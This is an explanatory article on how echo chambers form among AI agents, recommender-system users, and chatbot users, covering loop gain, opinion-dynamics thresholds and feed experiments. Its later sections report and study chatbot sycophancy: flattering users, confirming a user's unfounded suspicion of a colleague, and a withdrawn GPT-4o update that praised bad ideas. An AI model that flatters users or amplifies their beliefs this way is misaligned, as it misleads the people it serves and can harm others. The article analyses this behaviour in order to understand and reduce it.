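# Echo chambers in multi-agent and human-AI systems: how mutual convergence forms and which thresholds can prevent it

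## What an echo chamber is and what a threshold means

An echo chamber is a group whose members strengthen a shared belief or score mainly by hearing it back from one another. The members can be people, AI systems or a mixture, and two AI agents are enough. Suppose agent A checks one job that agent B did, finds it good and rates B at 10 points. B has checked nothing, but its software treats a high rating from A as a sign that A is a capable judge. It sets B's rating of A at 0.8 times A's rating of B, which gives 8. A's software then adds 0.8 times B's rating of A to the 10 points for the checked job, which raises A's rating of B to 16.4. B's rating of A rises to 13.1 in turn, and A's rating of B to 20.5. The two ratings eventually level off near 22.2 for A and 27.8 for B, although nobody has checked a second job.

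Engineers call this arrangement a feedback loop, because an output returns, directly or through others, as an input. Feedback loops are common and most are harmless. The important questions here are how far a loop inflates a belief beyond the evidence for it, and whether the inflation becomes unlimited past some point.

### Where the terms come from

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an extract from his 2001 book *Republic.com*, worried that too many people were hearing mostly "louder echoes of their own voices". The mechanism he described was group polarization, in which people who already lean one way tend to move further in that direction after discussion. One reason he gave is that a group that leans against gun control will produce many arguments against it and few for it, so even a member who weighs every argument fairly will drift further against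 it. The other is that people want their group to think well of them, so they shift towards its dominant position.

The term "filter bubble" is ten years newer. The activist Eli Pariser introduced it in a 2011 book. In an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described it as the personal universe of information that each user lives in online, which personalised filters build from what the user tends to click. In his original example, two friends searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and one got investment information while the other got news.

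As Bruns (2019) complains in *Filter bubble*, neither man defined his term precisely, so researchers had to supply their own definitions. A study that finds filter bubbles and a study that finds none may therefore not conflict. Bruns thinks there is little evidence for either phenomenon. For search engines, he cites three studies from 2018 that found large overlaps between the results different users saw.

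The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, drew the distinction that most later writers use. In an epistemic bubble, some relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident, because people get their news from friends they chose for other reasons. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble that technology produces. In an echo chamber, members hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Showing someone what they have missed can burst a bubble, but the same material may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members already have an explanation for why outsiders would say such things.

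Nguyen's definition is narrower than the one at the start of this section because it includes distrust of outsiders. The two agents that inflated each other's ratings had no opinion of outsiders. The wider definition is more useful for such groups, and distrust is better treated as something that makes an echo chamber harder to break than as part of the definition.

Homogenisation is a loss of variety across a whole population, whether or not its members become more extreme. It can happen without an echo. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate. Models can overlap in this way without seeing each other's answers.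 Some writers also use the older term "echo chamber" for this case. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares a set of agents with a shared bias to an echo chamber, although a shared bias can push all of them to the same mistake without any exchange. Cutting the links between agents would stop an echo but would not remove a shared bias.

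### When agreement counts as evidence

Whether agreement among agents is well founded depends on whether it rests on outside evidence or on the same evidence counted again. Outside evidence is information that the group did not produce, such as a measurement, a checked answer or an independent judgement. Agreement alone doesn't show that the group is right or that something has gone wrong. People who look at the same good evidence should end up agreeing, and even a move to the extremes can be in the right direction, as in Sunstein's examples of the antislavery and civil rights movements.

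Nguyen borrows an illustration from Wittgenstein in which a reader goes through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy of the headline as a further reason to believe it. Only the first copy gives any reason to believe it. The mistake is less obvious when nothing is copied. Someone convinced of the merits of the Paleo diet picks trusted advisers because they believe in it too, and then feels reassured when they all agree. Even if each adviser reached the view alone, choosing them for that belief guaranteed their agreement.

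Agreement can still have value when people rely on others for their views. Nguyen accepts an argument that the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey made against the stricter view. Most scientists who accept climate change rely on specialists rather than analysing the data themselves, but their agreement still counts for something because they have good reasons for choosing those specialists.

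How much, then, is one more voice worth? Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a preprint, gives a definition for the limiting case. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown fact, $R$ the reports already in hand and $Z$ a new report. The new report is worthless as evidence when

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

that is, when somebody who already has $R$ learns nothing further about $\Theta$ from $Z$. The wording of $Z$ does not come into it, and neither does the identity of whoever sent it. Bara also proves that no method that looks only at the reports can, in general, tell copies from independent confirmation, since identical sets of reports can come from either and warrant different beliefs.

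His experiments measured the damage using more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read synthetic documents. He held the underlying evidence fixed and raised the number of reports drawn from it from 1 to 32. A program that combined the reports as if they were independent reported steadily greater certainty, while the share of cases in which its stated range contained the true value fell from 0.940 to 0.263. When he instead held the number of reports fixed and raised the number of separate evidence sources from 1 to 16, the problem disappeared. He also tested a filter that merges similar-looking reports, but similarity of text was a poor guide to shared origin, at least for this filter. Changing how the reports were written moved the filter's count of distinct clusters by 1.425 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources moved it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable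 from zero.

Between a pure copy and a fresh observation lies a whole range. If the errors in $k$ reports have a common variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the reports are together worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a result of the decision theorists Clemen and Winkler that holds for normally distributed errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 and a million are worth just under 2.

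*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), also a preprint, gives the corresponding values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports when their errors are unrelated, 1.70 at a dependence of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and exactly 1 when they are copies. Telling a language model to count each source once is therefore right only for copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction exactly in all 744 test cases where the errors were unrelated, which moved their answers further from the correct probability. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. An operator who doesn't know how the reports depend on one another can't tell in advance whether the instruction will help.

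People make the same mistake without computers. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, and shows that a person's influence on the group then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) replaces one of the people with an AI system. The user treats her own information and the system's as independent when they overlap, so she takes agreement as confirmation. Her assumption does no harm if there is no overlap.

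In all of these cases the evidence flows one way, from a source to several reports to a reader. A loop is worse because it can keep creating overlap. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how this could happen between users and a chatbot. The model learns a user's belief because developers train models on what users say and prefer. When the user asks the model and gets the belief back, they mistake the answer for an independent opinion and become more confident. The model then learns from the more confident user, so each round counts the user's original evidence again.

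### The simplest loop

One line of arithmetic captures most of this:

new score = outside evidence + gain × old score

The gain, or loop gain, is the share of a small change that comes back after one trip round the loop. If the outside evidence adds 1 to the score in every round and the score starts at zero, the score after one round is 1 whatever the gain. From the second round on, the score depends on the gain.

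| Gain | Round 2 | Round 10 | Round 50 | Eventual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 6.51 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 50.0 | no limit; rises by 1 a round |
| 1.1 | 2.10 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit; rises ever faster |

For any gain $g$ of at least 0 and below 1, the score settles at $1/(1-g)$ times the evidence. This gives the 2 for a gain of 0.5 and the 10 for a gain of 0.9, and the multiplier reaches 100 at a gain of 0.99. A loop with a gain below 1 is therefore stable, but its score can still be badly inflated.

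The score in the 0.9 loop still depends on the evidence. If the outside evidence disappears, that score halves about every seven rounds, while the score in the 1.1 loop keeps growing. The gain also affects whether the group can correct a mistake. Each round multiplies earlier evidence by the gain, so in the 1.1 loop a measurement from 50 rounds ago weighs about 117 times as much as a new one. If the early measurements were off, later and better ones will not correct the score. In the 0.9 loop, a measurement from 50 rounds ago weighs only about half a percent as much as a new one.

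For two agents, the gain of a full round trip is the product of their weights. In the opening example, each agent passed on 0.8 of the other's rating, so the gain was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dividing the 10 points of evidence by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 gives 27.8, the value at which A's rating stopped. If one agent over-reacts, the ratings will still settle as long as the other is cautious enough. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, multiply to 0.75, which is below 1. Qiu and colleagues use the same product in their model, where the weights are each side's trust in the other. When many users share one chatbot, the gain also rises with the number of users.

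The equation also covers Nguyen's two cases. When outside voices are missing, little outside evidence reaches the group. When outside voices are heard but distrusted, members give their evidence a weight close to zero, so sending more of it changes little.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on these systems use "threshold" to mean at least three different things, and readers can easily apply a number meant for one to another by mistake.

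The self-amplification threshold is the value of a system's parameters at which the loop gain reaches 1. It depends on how strongly the parts respond to one another. In the simple loop, the starting score does not affect it.

A tipping point is a matter of where the group currently stands: the share of agents, or the starting imbalance, beyond which the group moves to another stable state. Sunstein explains it through the sociologist Mark Granovetter's idea that each person has an individual threshold, the number of others who must act first. Take ten people. One acts unprompted, two will act once two others have, and the remaining seven wait for three, four, five and so on up to nine. Left alone, the group stays at one. If anything at all brings in a second person, a third follows, then a fourth, and soon all ten have acted. The same ten people, with the same dispositions, can rest at one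 or at ten, and the tipping point between them is two. (The confidence threshold in what modellers call bounded-confidence models is an individual rule of a different sort, the largest gap in opinion across which one agent still influences another, as Morini, Cau and colleagues (2024), in *From Perils to Possibilities*, explain.)

Real rating scales have a maximum, so a score with a gain above 1 climbs until it reaches that maximum and stays there. If the gain is low for small scores and high for larger ones, the system may have two stable states, one at a low score and one at the maximum, with a tipping point between them.

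The alarm level is the value of a monitored measure at which an operator decides to act. The operator chooses this level and can change it quickly without altering how the system behaves, whereas self-amplification thresholds and tipping points are properties of the system that somebody has to derive or measure. A lower alarm level gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If the operator sets it at three times the outside evidence, the loop with a gain of 0.5 never reaches it. The 1.1 loop sets it off in round 3 and the 0.9 loop in round 4, so the alarm barely distinguishes the 1.1 loop, whose score would have kept growing, from the 0.9 loop, whose score would have levelled off at 10.

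Comparing successive increases in the score is a better way to tell the two loops apart. The ratio of each increase to the one before it equals the gain, which is 0.9 in one loop and 1.1 in the other. This works only while the outside evidence holds steady. In a running system, new evidence arrives at the same time as the echo, so the operator needs a separate record of that evidence to know whether the evidence or the echo moved the score.

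## Recommender systems and the people who use them

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, products or people to show each user of a platform. Most such systems learn from clicks. When someone clicks on a post, the system counts the click as a sign of interest and ranks similar posts higher. The person then sees more of those posts, and clicks on some of them partly because they are at the top of the screen. The system learns from these clicks too, so its data about what the person likes partly reflects its own earlier choices.

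Suppose two videos are equally good and the first ten viewers happen to split six to four. The system puts the leader in the top slot, which attracts 80% of clicks whatever is in it. After another 100 clicks the count is 86 to 24. Viewers now seem to prefer the first video by more than three to one, but only the first ten clicks carried any information about the videos. The other hundred measured the slot. (AI agents that see how often others have recommended an item can build up the same kind of lead.)

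In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated recommenders that train on clicks their own earlier recommendations had influenced. This feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike without giving them more of what they valued. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar loop using film ratings. Over successive rounds, the recommendations shifted towards popular films and the range of films recommended across all users shrank. These effects were generally stronger for users in a minority group.

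This homogenisation can happen without anyone changing their mind. On a social network, though, the recommended items are other people's opinions, and people may change their own after reading them. To study these changes, modellers need a rule for who influences whom.

### Averaging with people who already roughly agree

The usual rule for updating opinions is bounded confidence, in which people consider only opinions within a tolerance, ε, of their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two versions of the model date from around 2000, one by Deffuant, Weisbuch and others and one by Hegselmann and Krause. Both repeatedly average opinions, as *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) explains, so they suit questions that allow compromise, such as how much to spend on something, but not yes-or-no choices.

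In Deffuant's version, two people meet at a time. If their opinions are within a tolerance ε of each other, each moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the other. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) illustrates this with a town debating a tram line. Alice is fully in favour, at 1.0, and Bob is at 0.6. If ε is 0.4 and the fraction is one half, they both end up at 0.8.

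The order of meetings can decide the outcome. Celia, a third resident, starts at 0.4. If Alice and Bob talk first, they end up just close enough to Celia for all three to reach agreement. If Bob talks to Celia first, they settle at 0.5, and Alice, half a point away, remains too far from both to hear from either again.

In Hegselmann and Krause's version, everyone updates at once. Each person adopts the average of all opinions within ε, their own included:

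$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad N_i(t)=\{j:|x_j(t)-x_i(t)|\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $N_i(t)$ is the set of people that $i$ takes into account. For example, three people might start with opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| ε | After round 1 | After round 2 | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 3 |
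| 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.9 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.35, 0.533, 0.7 | 0.528, 0.528, 0.528 | 1 |

When ε is 0.25, no two people's opinions are close enough for them to hear each other. At 0.35, the lower two opinions merge and the third stays separate. At 0.45, the person in the middle hears both of the others, and they both hear her. This brings the two at the ends close enough to hear each other in the second round.

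The tolerance a group needs to converge also depends on its members' opinions. With an ε of 0.35, the original three people stayed divided, but if a fourth joins at 0.75, all four converge at about 0.59 in three rounds. In a population of thousands, someone usually holds an opinion in each gap.

In Deffuant's version, everyone in a large population with evenly spread opinions ends up in one group when ε is above one half. Fortunato, in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 10,000 agents who could all talk to one another. Almost no runs reached complete consensus for ε up to about 0.46, and all did above 0.5. He found the same threshold whatever the shape of the network. Mathematicians later confirmed the value, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025).

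The consensus threshold is less clear-cut in Hegselmann and Krause's version. In simulations where everyone can hear everyone, it is about 0.2. *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann* conjectures from numerical evidence that this value holds whenever people's number of contacts grows without limit as the population grows, and that otherwise the threshold is one half. Real users follow a limited number of accounts however large the platform becomes, so one half seems to be the relevant value for them. Li (2024), in *A straightforward proof of the critical value in the Hegselmann-Krause model*, proved that an ε of one half or more is enough for consensus as the population grows, but not how much smaller ε could be. *Dynamical phase transitions in Hegselmann-Krause model of opinion dynamics and consensus* (2014) notes that one approximation method gives two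 conflicting answers. According to *Opinion dynamics*, the transition from division to consensus is irregular and non-monotonic, so a slightly larger ε can leave a population more divided.

A tolerance ε above one half prevents separate echo chambers by putting everyone in the same one, so these thresholds should not be read as safety limits. No outside evidence enters either version of the model after the start, and the final opinion is roughly an average of the starting ones. Any bias the starting opinions shared therefore survives, and nobody remains outside the chamber to point it out.

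A platform can also set the tolerance itself. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) analyses a recommender that shows each user only people whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of their own. The result is a Hegselmann–Krause model with that distance as ε, even if the users would listen to anyone.

Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, compared the contacts of Reddit and Twitter users with contacts drawn from reshuffled networks. The opinions of a user's real contacts covered a narrower range than chance would produce. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations for replies on US politics and on Covid, and the pattern was stronger for the accounts people followed than for those they replied to. This fits bounded confidence, in which users have a limited tolerance for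 differing opinions, but there are other explanations. Users may have picked like-minded contacts or drifted towards the opinions of the contacts they had, or a recommender may have introduced them to like-minded people.

### When the recommender suggests people

A platform that recommends accounts to follow changes the network. A user who accepts a suggestion hears from someone new and probably pays less attention to someone else. The user's opinion may then shift, which changes the next suggestion.

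In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) simulated several algorithms that recommend new contacts, including a version of the method behind Twitter's "Who to Follow". Each time a simulated user accepted a recommendation, she dropped one old contact at random. In these simulations, recommenders could significantly strengthen echo chambers, but only if like-minded people were already considerably more likely to be connected (homophily). If the network had already split into separate camps, the recommender made almost no difference or even helped slightly. Both findings held under two very different models of opinion change, bounded confidence and one in which agents run experiments and share the results.

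A simple calculation suggests why the effect of a recommender that does not use opinions would depend on the starting network. Many such systems recommend the people who share the most contacts with the user. If there are two camps of equal size and 70% of everyone's links stay within their own camp, a random friend of a friend is in the user's own camp 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A system that always recommends the person with the most shared contacts will turn this modest bias into a much larger one. There is no bias to amplify if only half of the links stay within the camp, and little room for further change if nearly all of them do.

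Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, a preprint, separated the two kinds of similarity. Their recommender suggests people partly because they hold similar opinions and partly because they share contacts, and the modellers can vary the mix. Opinions run from negative to positive, with 0 as neutral, and update by

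$$x_i(t+1)=\gamma x_i(t)+K\,\overline{\tanh(\alpha x_j(t))},$$

where the bar means an average over $i$'s contacts, $\gamma$ is how much of an opinion survives from one round to the next, $K$ is the strength of social influence and $\alpha$ is how strongly people respond to mild opinions. The main settings were γ = 0.99, K = 0.1 and α = 0.3.

These settings put the loop gain above 1. While opinions are close to neutral, $\tanh(\alpha x)$ is nearly $\alpha x$, so a lean shared by the whole group is multiplied each round by 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02. It grows until it levels off near 10. The threshold for self-amplification would be at α = 0.1. The group therefore reaches an extreme position even without a recommender, but with fixed or random contacts everyone reaches the same one. The recommender determines whether the population ends up with one extreme position or several.

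When the recommender relied mostly on similar opinions, the population shifted suddenly from consensus to polarization at a similarity strength of about 1. At that strength, the recommender is about twice as likely to suggest one person as another whose opinion is twice as far from the user's. The threshold was higher when the recommender relied mostly on shared contacts. Relying mostly on similar opinions led to two camps of roughly equal size with no links between them, whereas relying mostly on shared contacts led to one large majority and many small dissenting groups.

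Opinions were least extreme, and the network stayed connected, when the recommender gave between half and three quarters of the weight to strong opinion similarity and the rest to a weak preference for shared contacts. When similarity had less than half the weight, one side took over completely. Above three quarters, the two sides drifted apart and their opinions hardened. These thresholds come from a model in which users accept every suggestion, so no platform could adopt them as settings. The useful finding is the qualitative one that a few links chosen for some reason other than agreement can keep a network connected.

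Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) studied whether people who see recommended posts separate before or after they disagree. Their preprint, *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 agents who each followed about 15 others and also saw ten recommended posts. The agents averaged the opinions they could tolerate, and sometimes replaced an author they disagreed with by following one whose recommended post they liked. The network split before opinions polarized if agents changed their minds slowly compared with how often they changed whom they followed, and afterwards if they changed their minds quickly.

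When the two speeds were similar, recommending posts by closeness of opinion pushed the population towards splitting first. An operator who monitored only the spread of opinions would see little wrong, although the users had already stopped hearing from one another. Without reposting, these populations almost always reached consensus in the end. When agents could repost, a significant share ended up polarized instead, and unfollowing rose by 34%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms change their recommender as a discussion develops, but say their measures first need calibrating on real data.

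### Simulations with language-model agents

Agents in these models exchange numbers rather than the arguments real people use. Many researchers now simulate users with language models, giving each a written profile, so that the agents read and write posts. The results look more like a social network but are not necessarily more reliable.

In the preprint *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing one design choice at a time. Their echo-chamber simulation had 100 agents who could post, repost, reply or do nothing in each of 15 rounds. The researchers ran each condition 30 times, mainly with GPT-5.2. The agents' views on AI regulation were fixed, so the simulation measured who interacted with whom.

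A modest increase in initial links between like-minded agents raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 46% to 54%. A further increase left it at 54%. The share was 76% when supporters of regulation had the most connections and 69% when opponents did. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share from 54% to 57%. How much the agents remembered and how often they were active made no significant difference.

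Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because adding like-minded links changes the network itself. A companion experiment with a cooperation game is more worrying. Rewriting an agent's profile from prose into a bullet list with the same meaning lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, but changed it by only about one point in DeepSeek-V3.2. Testing only one of these models would have misled a researcher about the other.

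The rule for choosing contacts can matter more than the starting network. In the preprint *Agent-based Modeling*, Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) mixed language-model agents with rule-based ones, using opinions taken from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. Echo chambers formed in every mixture, whatever network the agents started from. Differences in set-up explain why this seems to contradict the results of Ye and colleagues and Cinus and colleagues. Jiang's agents replaced all their contacts every round with the five agents closest to their own original views, so the starting network soon disappeared, whereas Ye's agents could not change their contacts.

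Jiang and colleagues also found that populations of language-model agents were less polarized than rule-based ones, largely because the agents gave up their original positions. Measuring only disagreement would make this look like an improvement.

In *MTOS* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents discussed several topics at once. Echo chambers grew stronger when views on the topics were positively correlated and weaker when they were negatively correlated. Unrelated topics also weakened echo chambers by competing for attention.

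Studies can also miscount echo chambers. Kataoka and colleagues define an echo chamber as a group whose members have similar opinions, listen mainly to one another, and do not grow less similar over time. They published a corrected version of their study after discovering that a coding error in the last measure had made every echo-chamber figure in the original incorrect. The corrected results still supported five of their six hypotheses.

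### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments avoid these problems by changing what real people see. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change detectably. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

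In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube look-alike site with real videos. Across four experiments, they gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations and found that these short exposures had limited effects on policy views.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment on X that did find an effect. A browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Users who saw less hostility felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by slightly more than 2 points on a 100-point scale in each case. The treatment changed how much hostility users saw, which is different from how much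 agreement they saw.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for some of the earlier null results. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants had previously used one feed and some the other, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

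Switching on the algorithmic feed moved political opinion in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), on an index that combined policy priorities with views on current events. Among users who switched to it, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithmic feed off changed none of the political attitudes. More people had started on the algorithmic feed (3,759) than on the chronological one (1,206), so a lack of participants does not explain this result. Neither switch affected party identification or dislike of the other party.

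The researchers attribute this to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so users who later switch the algorithm off still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had one earlier.

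The experiment assigned feeds at random, but it did not control which feed people had used before. People who had chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default, may simply be easier to influence in this way.

The algorithm moved people in one direction on average, whereas an echo chamber in the usual sense would strengthen whatever each group already believed. However, its effect on views of the investigations into Trump did appear to be concentrated among his more loyal supporters. The experiment shows one part of the loop, in which recommendations lead people to follow accounts that can keep shaping what they see after the recommender is turned off.

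Simulations produce dramatic splits where experiments find small effects or none, partly because the two may cover different lengths of time. Dantas Franco's simulations ran for up to 3,000 rounds, and nobody knows how many rounds correspond to seven weeks on X. The models also leave out everything that might hold opinions in place. Real users have jobs, families, newspapers and long-standing party loyalties, and they ignore most recommendations.

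The experiments change the feed of a few thousand people while millions of others stay on the old one, so they can miss effects on the whole network. If the algorithm influences what everybody posts or whom everybody follows, it affects participants on both feeds, and comparing them will not reveal that effect. The simulations model this kind of network-wide effect, and I would not take a null result for individual users as evidence against it. But the simulations are not evidence for it either, because no field experiment has measured a tolerance or a loop gain on a real platform to compare with their thresholds.

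### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates recommenders without using any such threshold. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to civic discourse and elections.

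The Act sets no numeric limit on how similar recommended posts may be, how much of a feed may come from like-minded sources or how strongly a ranking may respond to past clicks. The figure of 45 million only determines which companies have the extra duties. The option without profiling resembles the switch that Gauthier and colleagues tested in the United States, where turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the views of people who had already been using it. If European users respond the same way, the option will have more effect on people who choose it when they open an account than on people who choose it years later.

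## One person and one chatbot

A recommender system chooses among posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one user, using what that user has just typed. The feedback loop between user and chatbot can therefore be much tighter.

Suppose a user suspects that a colleague is taking credit for her work, and asks a chatbot whether she is right to worry. The chatbot replies that her instincts sound sensible and lists three ways people steal credit. She remembers a meeting that fits one of them and becomes more certain. She then describes the meeting to the chatbot as proof and asks what else to look for. The chatbot's next reply is based on the whole conversation, including her new certainty, so it treats the theft as a fact. After an hour she has a detailed case against her colleague, all of it from her own memory or from a chatbot whose only information about him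 is what she typed.

The chatbot contributes to the echo chamber through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes it less accurate, and the user mistakes the agreement for an outside opinion. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) compare the result to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the user and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. Because no people took part and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, the simulation does not show how a real user would respond.

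### Why chatbots agree with people

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using human ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare sample replies, and the training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate, as Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) explain in the preprint *An Echo Chamber of One*. A rater who knows little about tax law cannot check a claim about it, but can easily tell whether the reply agrees with him. The model therefore learns to agree, and it carries that habit into conversations with everyone else. (Some developers also use other models as raters, which creates a different loop.)

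In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues found that people became more extreme in their views and more certain of them after brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. Participants also rated the chatbot's replies as better and were more willing to use it again.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, for this reason. Soon after its release on 25 April, users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This may have weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the new version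 was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automatic tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and a trial that measures what users like is unlikely to detect a model that pleases them too much.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company claims GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, and independent researchers have found later models less likely to reinforce delusions.

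### How a rational user can be misled

People who hear about these cases may assume that the user was careless or gullible. In the preprint *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot. She wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

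1. She voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π, the chatbot makes whatever claim about these facts best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
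4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and reports accurately.

The parameter π is the chatbot's degree of sycophancy. If $p_t$ is her probability, in round $t$, that vaccines are dangerous, the update is

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\times\begin{cases}1.5 & \text{if the reply supports the false view}\\ 1/1.5 & \text{if it supports the true one}\end{cases}$$

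Once a simulated user has heard 12 more replies for the false view than for the true one, she is over 99% sure of the false view, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π). With an honest chatbot, almost no users spiralled. With π at 1, half did, because the replies reinforced whichever opinion the user had voiced first. Even with π at 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an honest chatbot.

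The table shows the chance that the user ever becomes 99% sure of the false view under the same rules, but in a conversation of unlimited length. Its rates are therefore somewhat higher than those for 100 rounds.

| Sycophancy (π) | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

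The last column shows one possible remedy, stopping the chatbot from making false statements. This helps a great deal, but a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which truths to report. Suppose it reports ten true items, each favouring a claim by 1.5 to 1. A user who starts at 50% and thinks nobody selected the items multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times, ending at about 58 to 1, or about 98%. If the chatbot picked those ten from an evenly split pool of twenty, seeing the full pool would have left her at 50%.

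A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can also create a tipping point. When π is 1, the tipping point is about 71% confidence in the false view. Below that level, the replies on average move the user back towards the truth, but above it she voices the false view so often that more than half of the replies support it. The tipping point rises to about 92% when π is 0.5, and there is no tipping point when π is below about 0.42.

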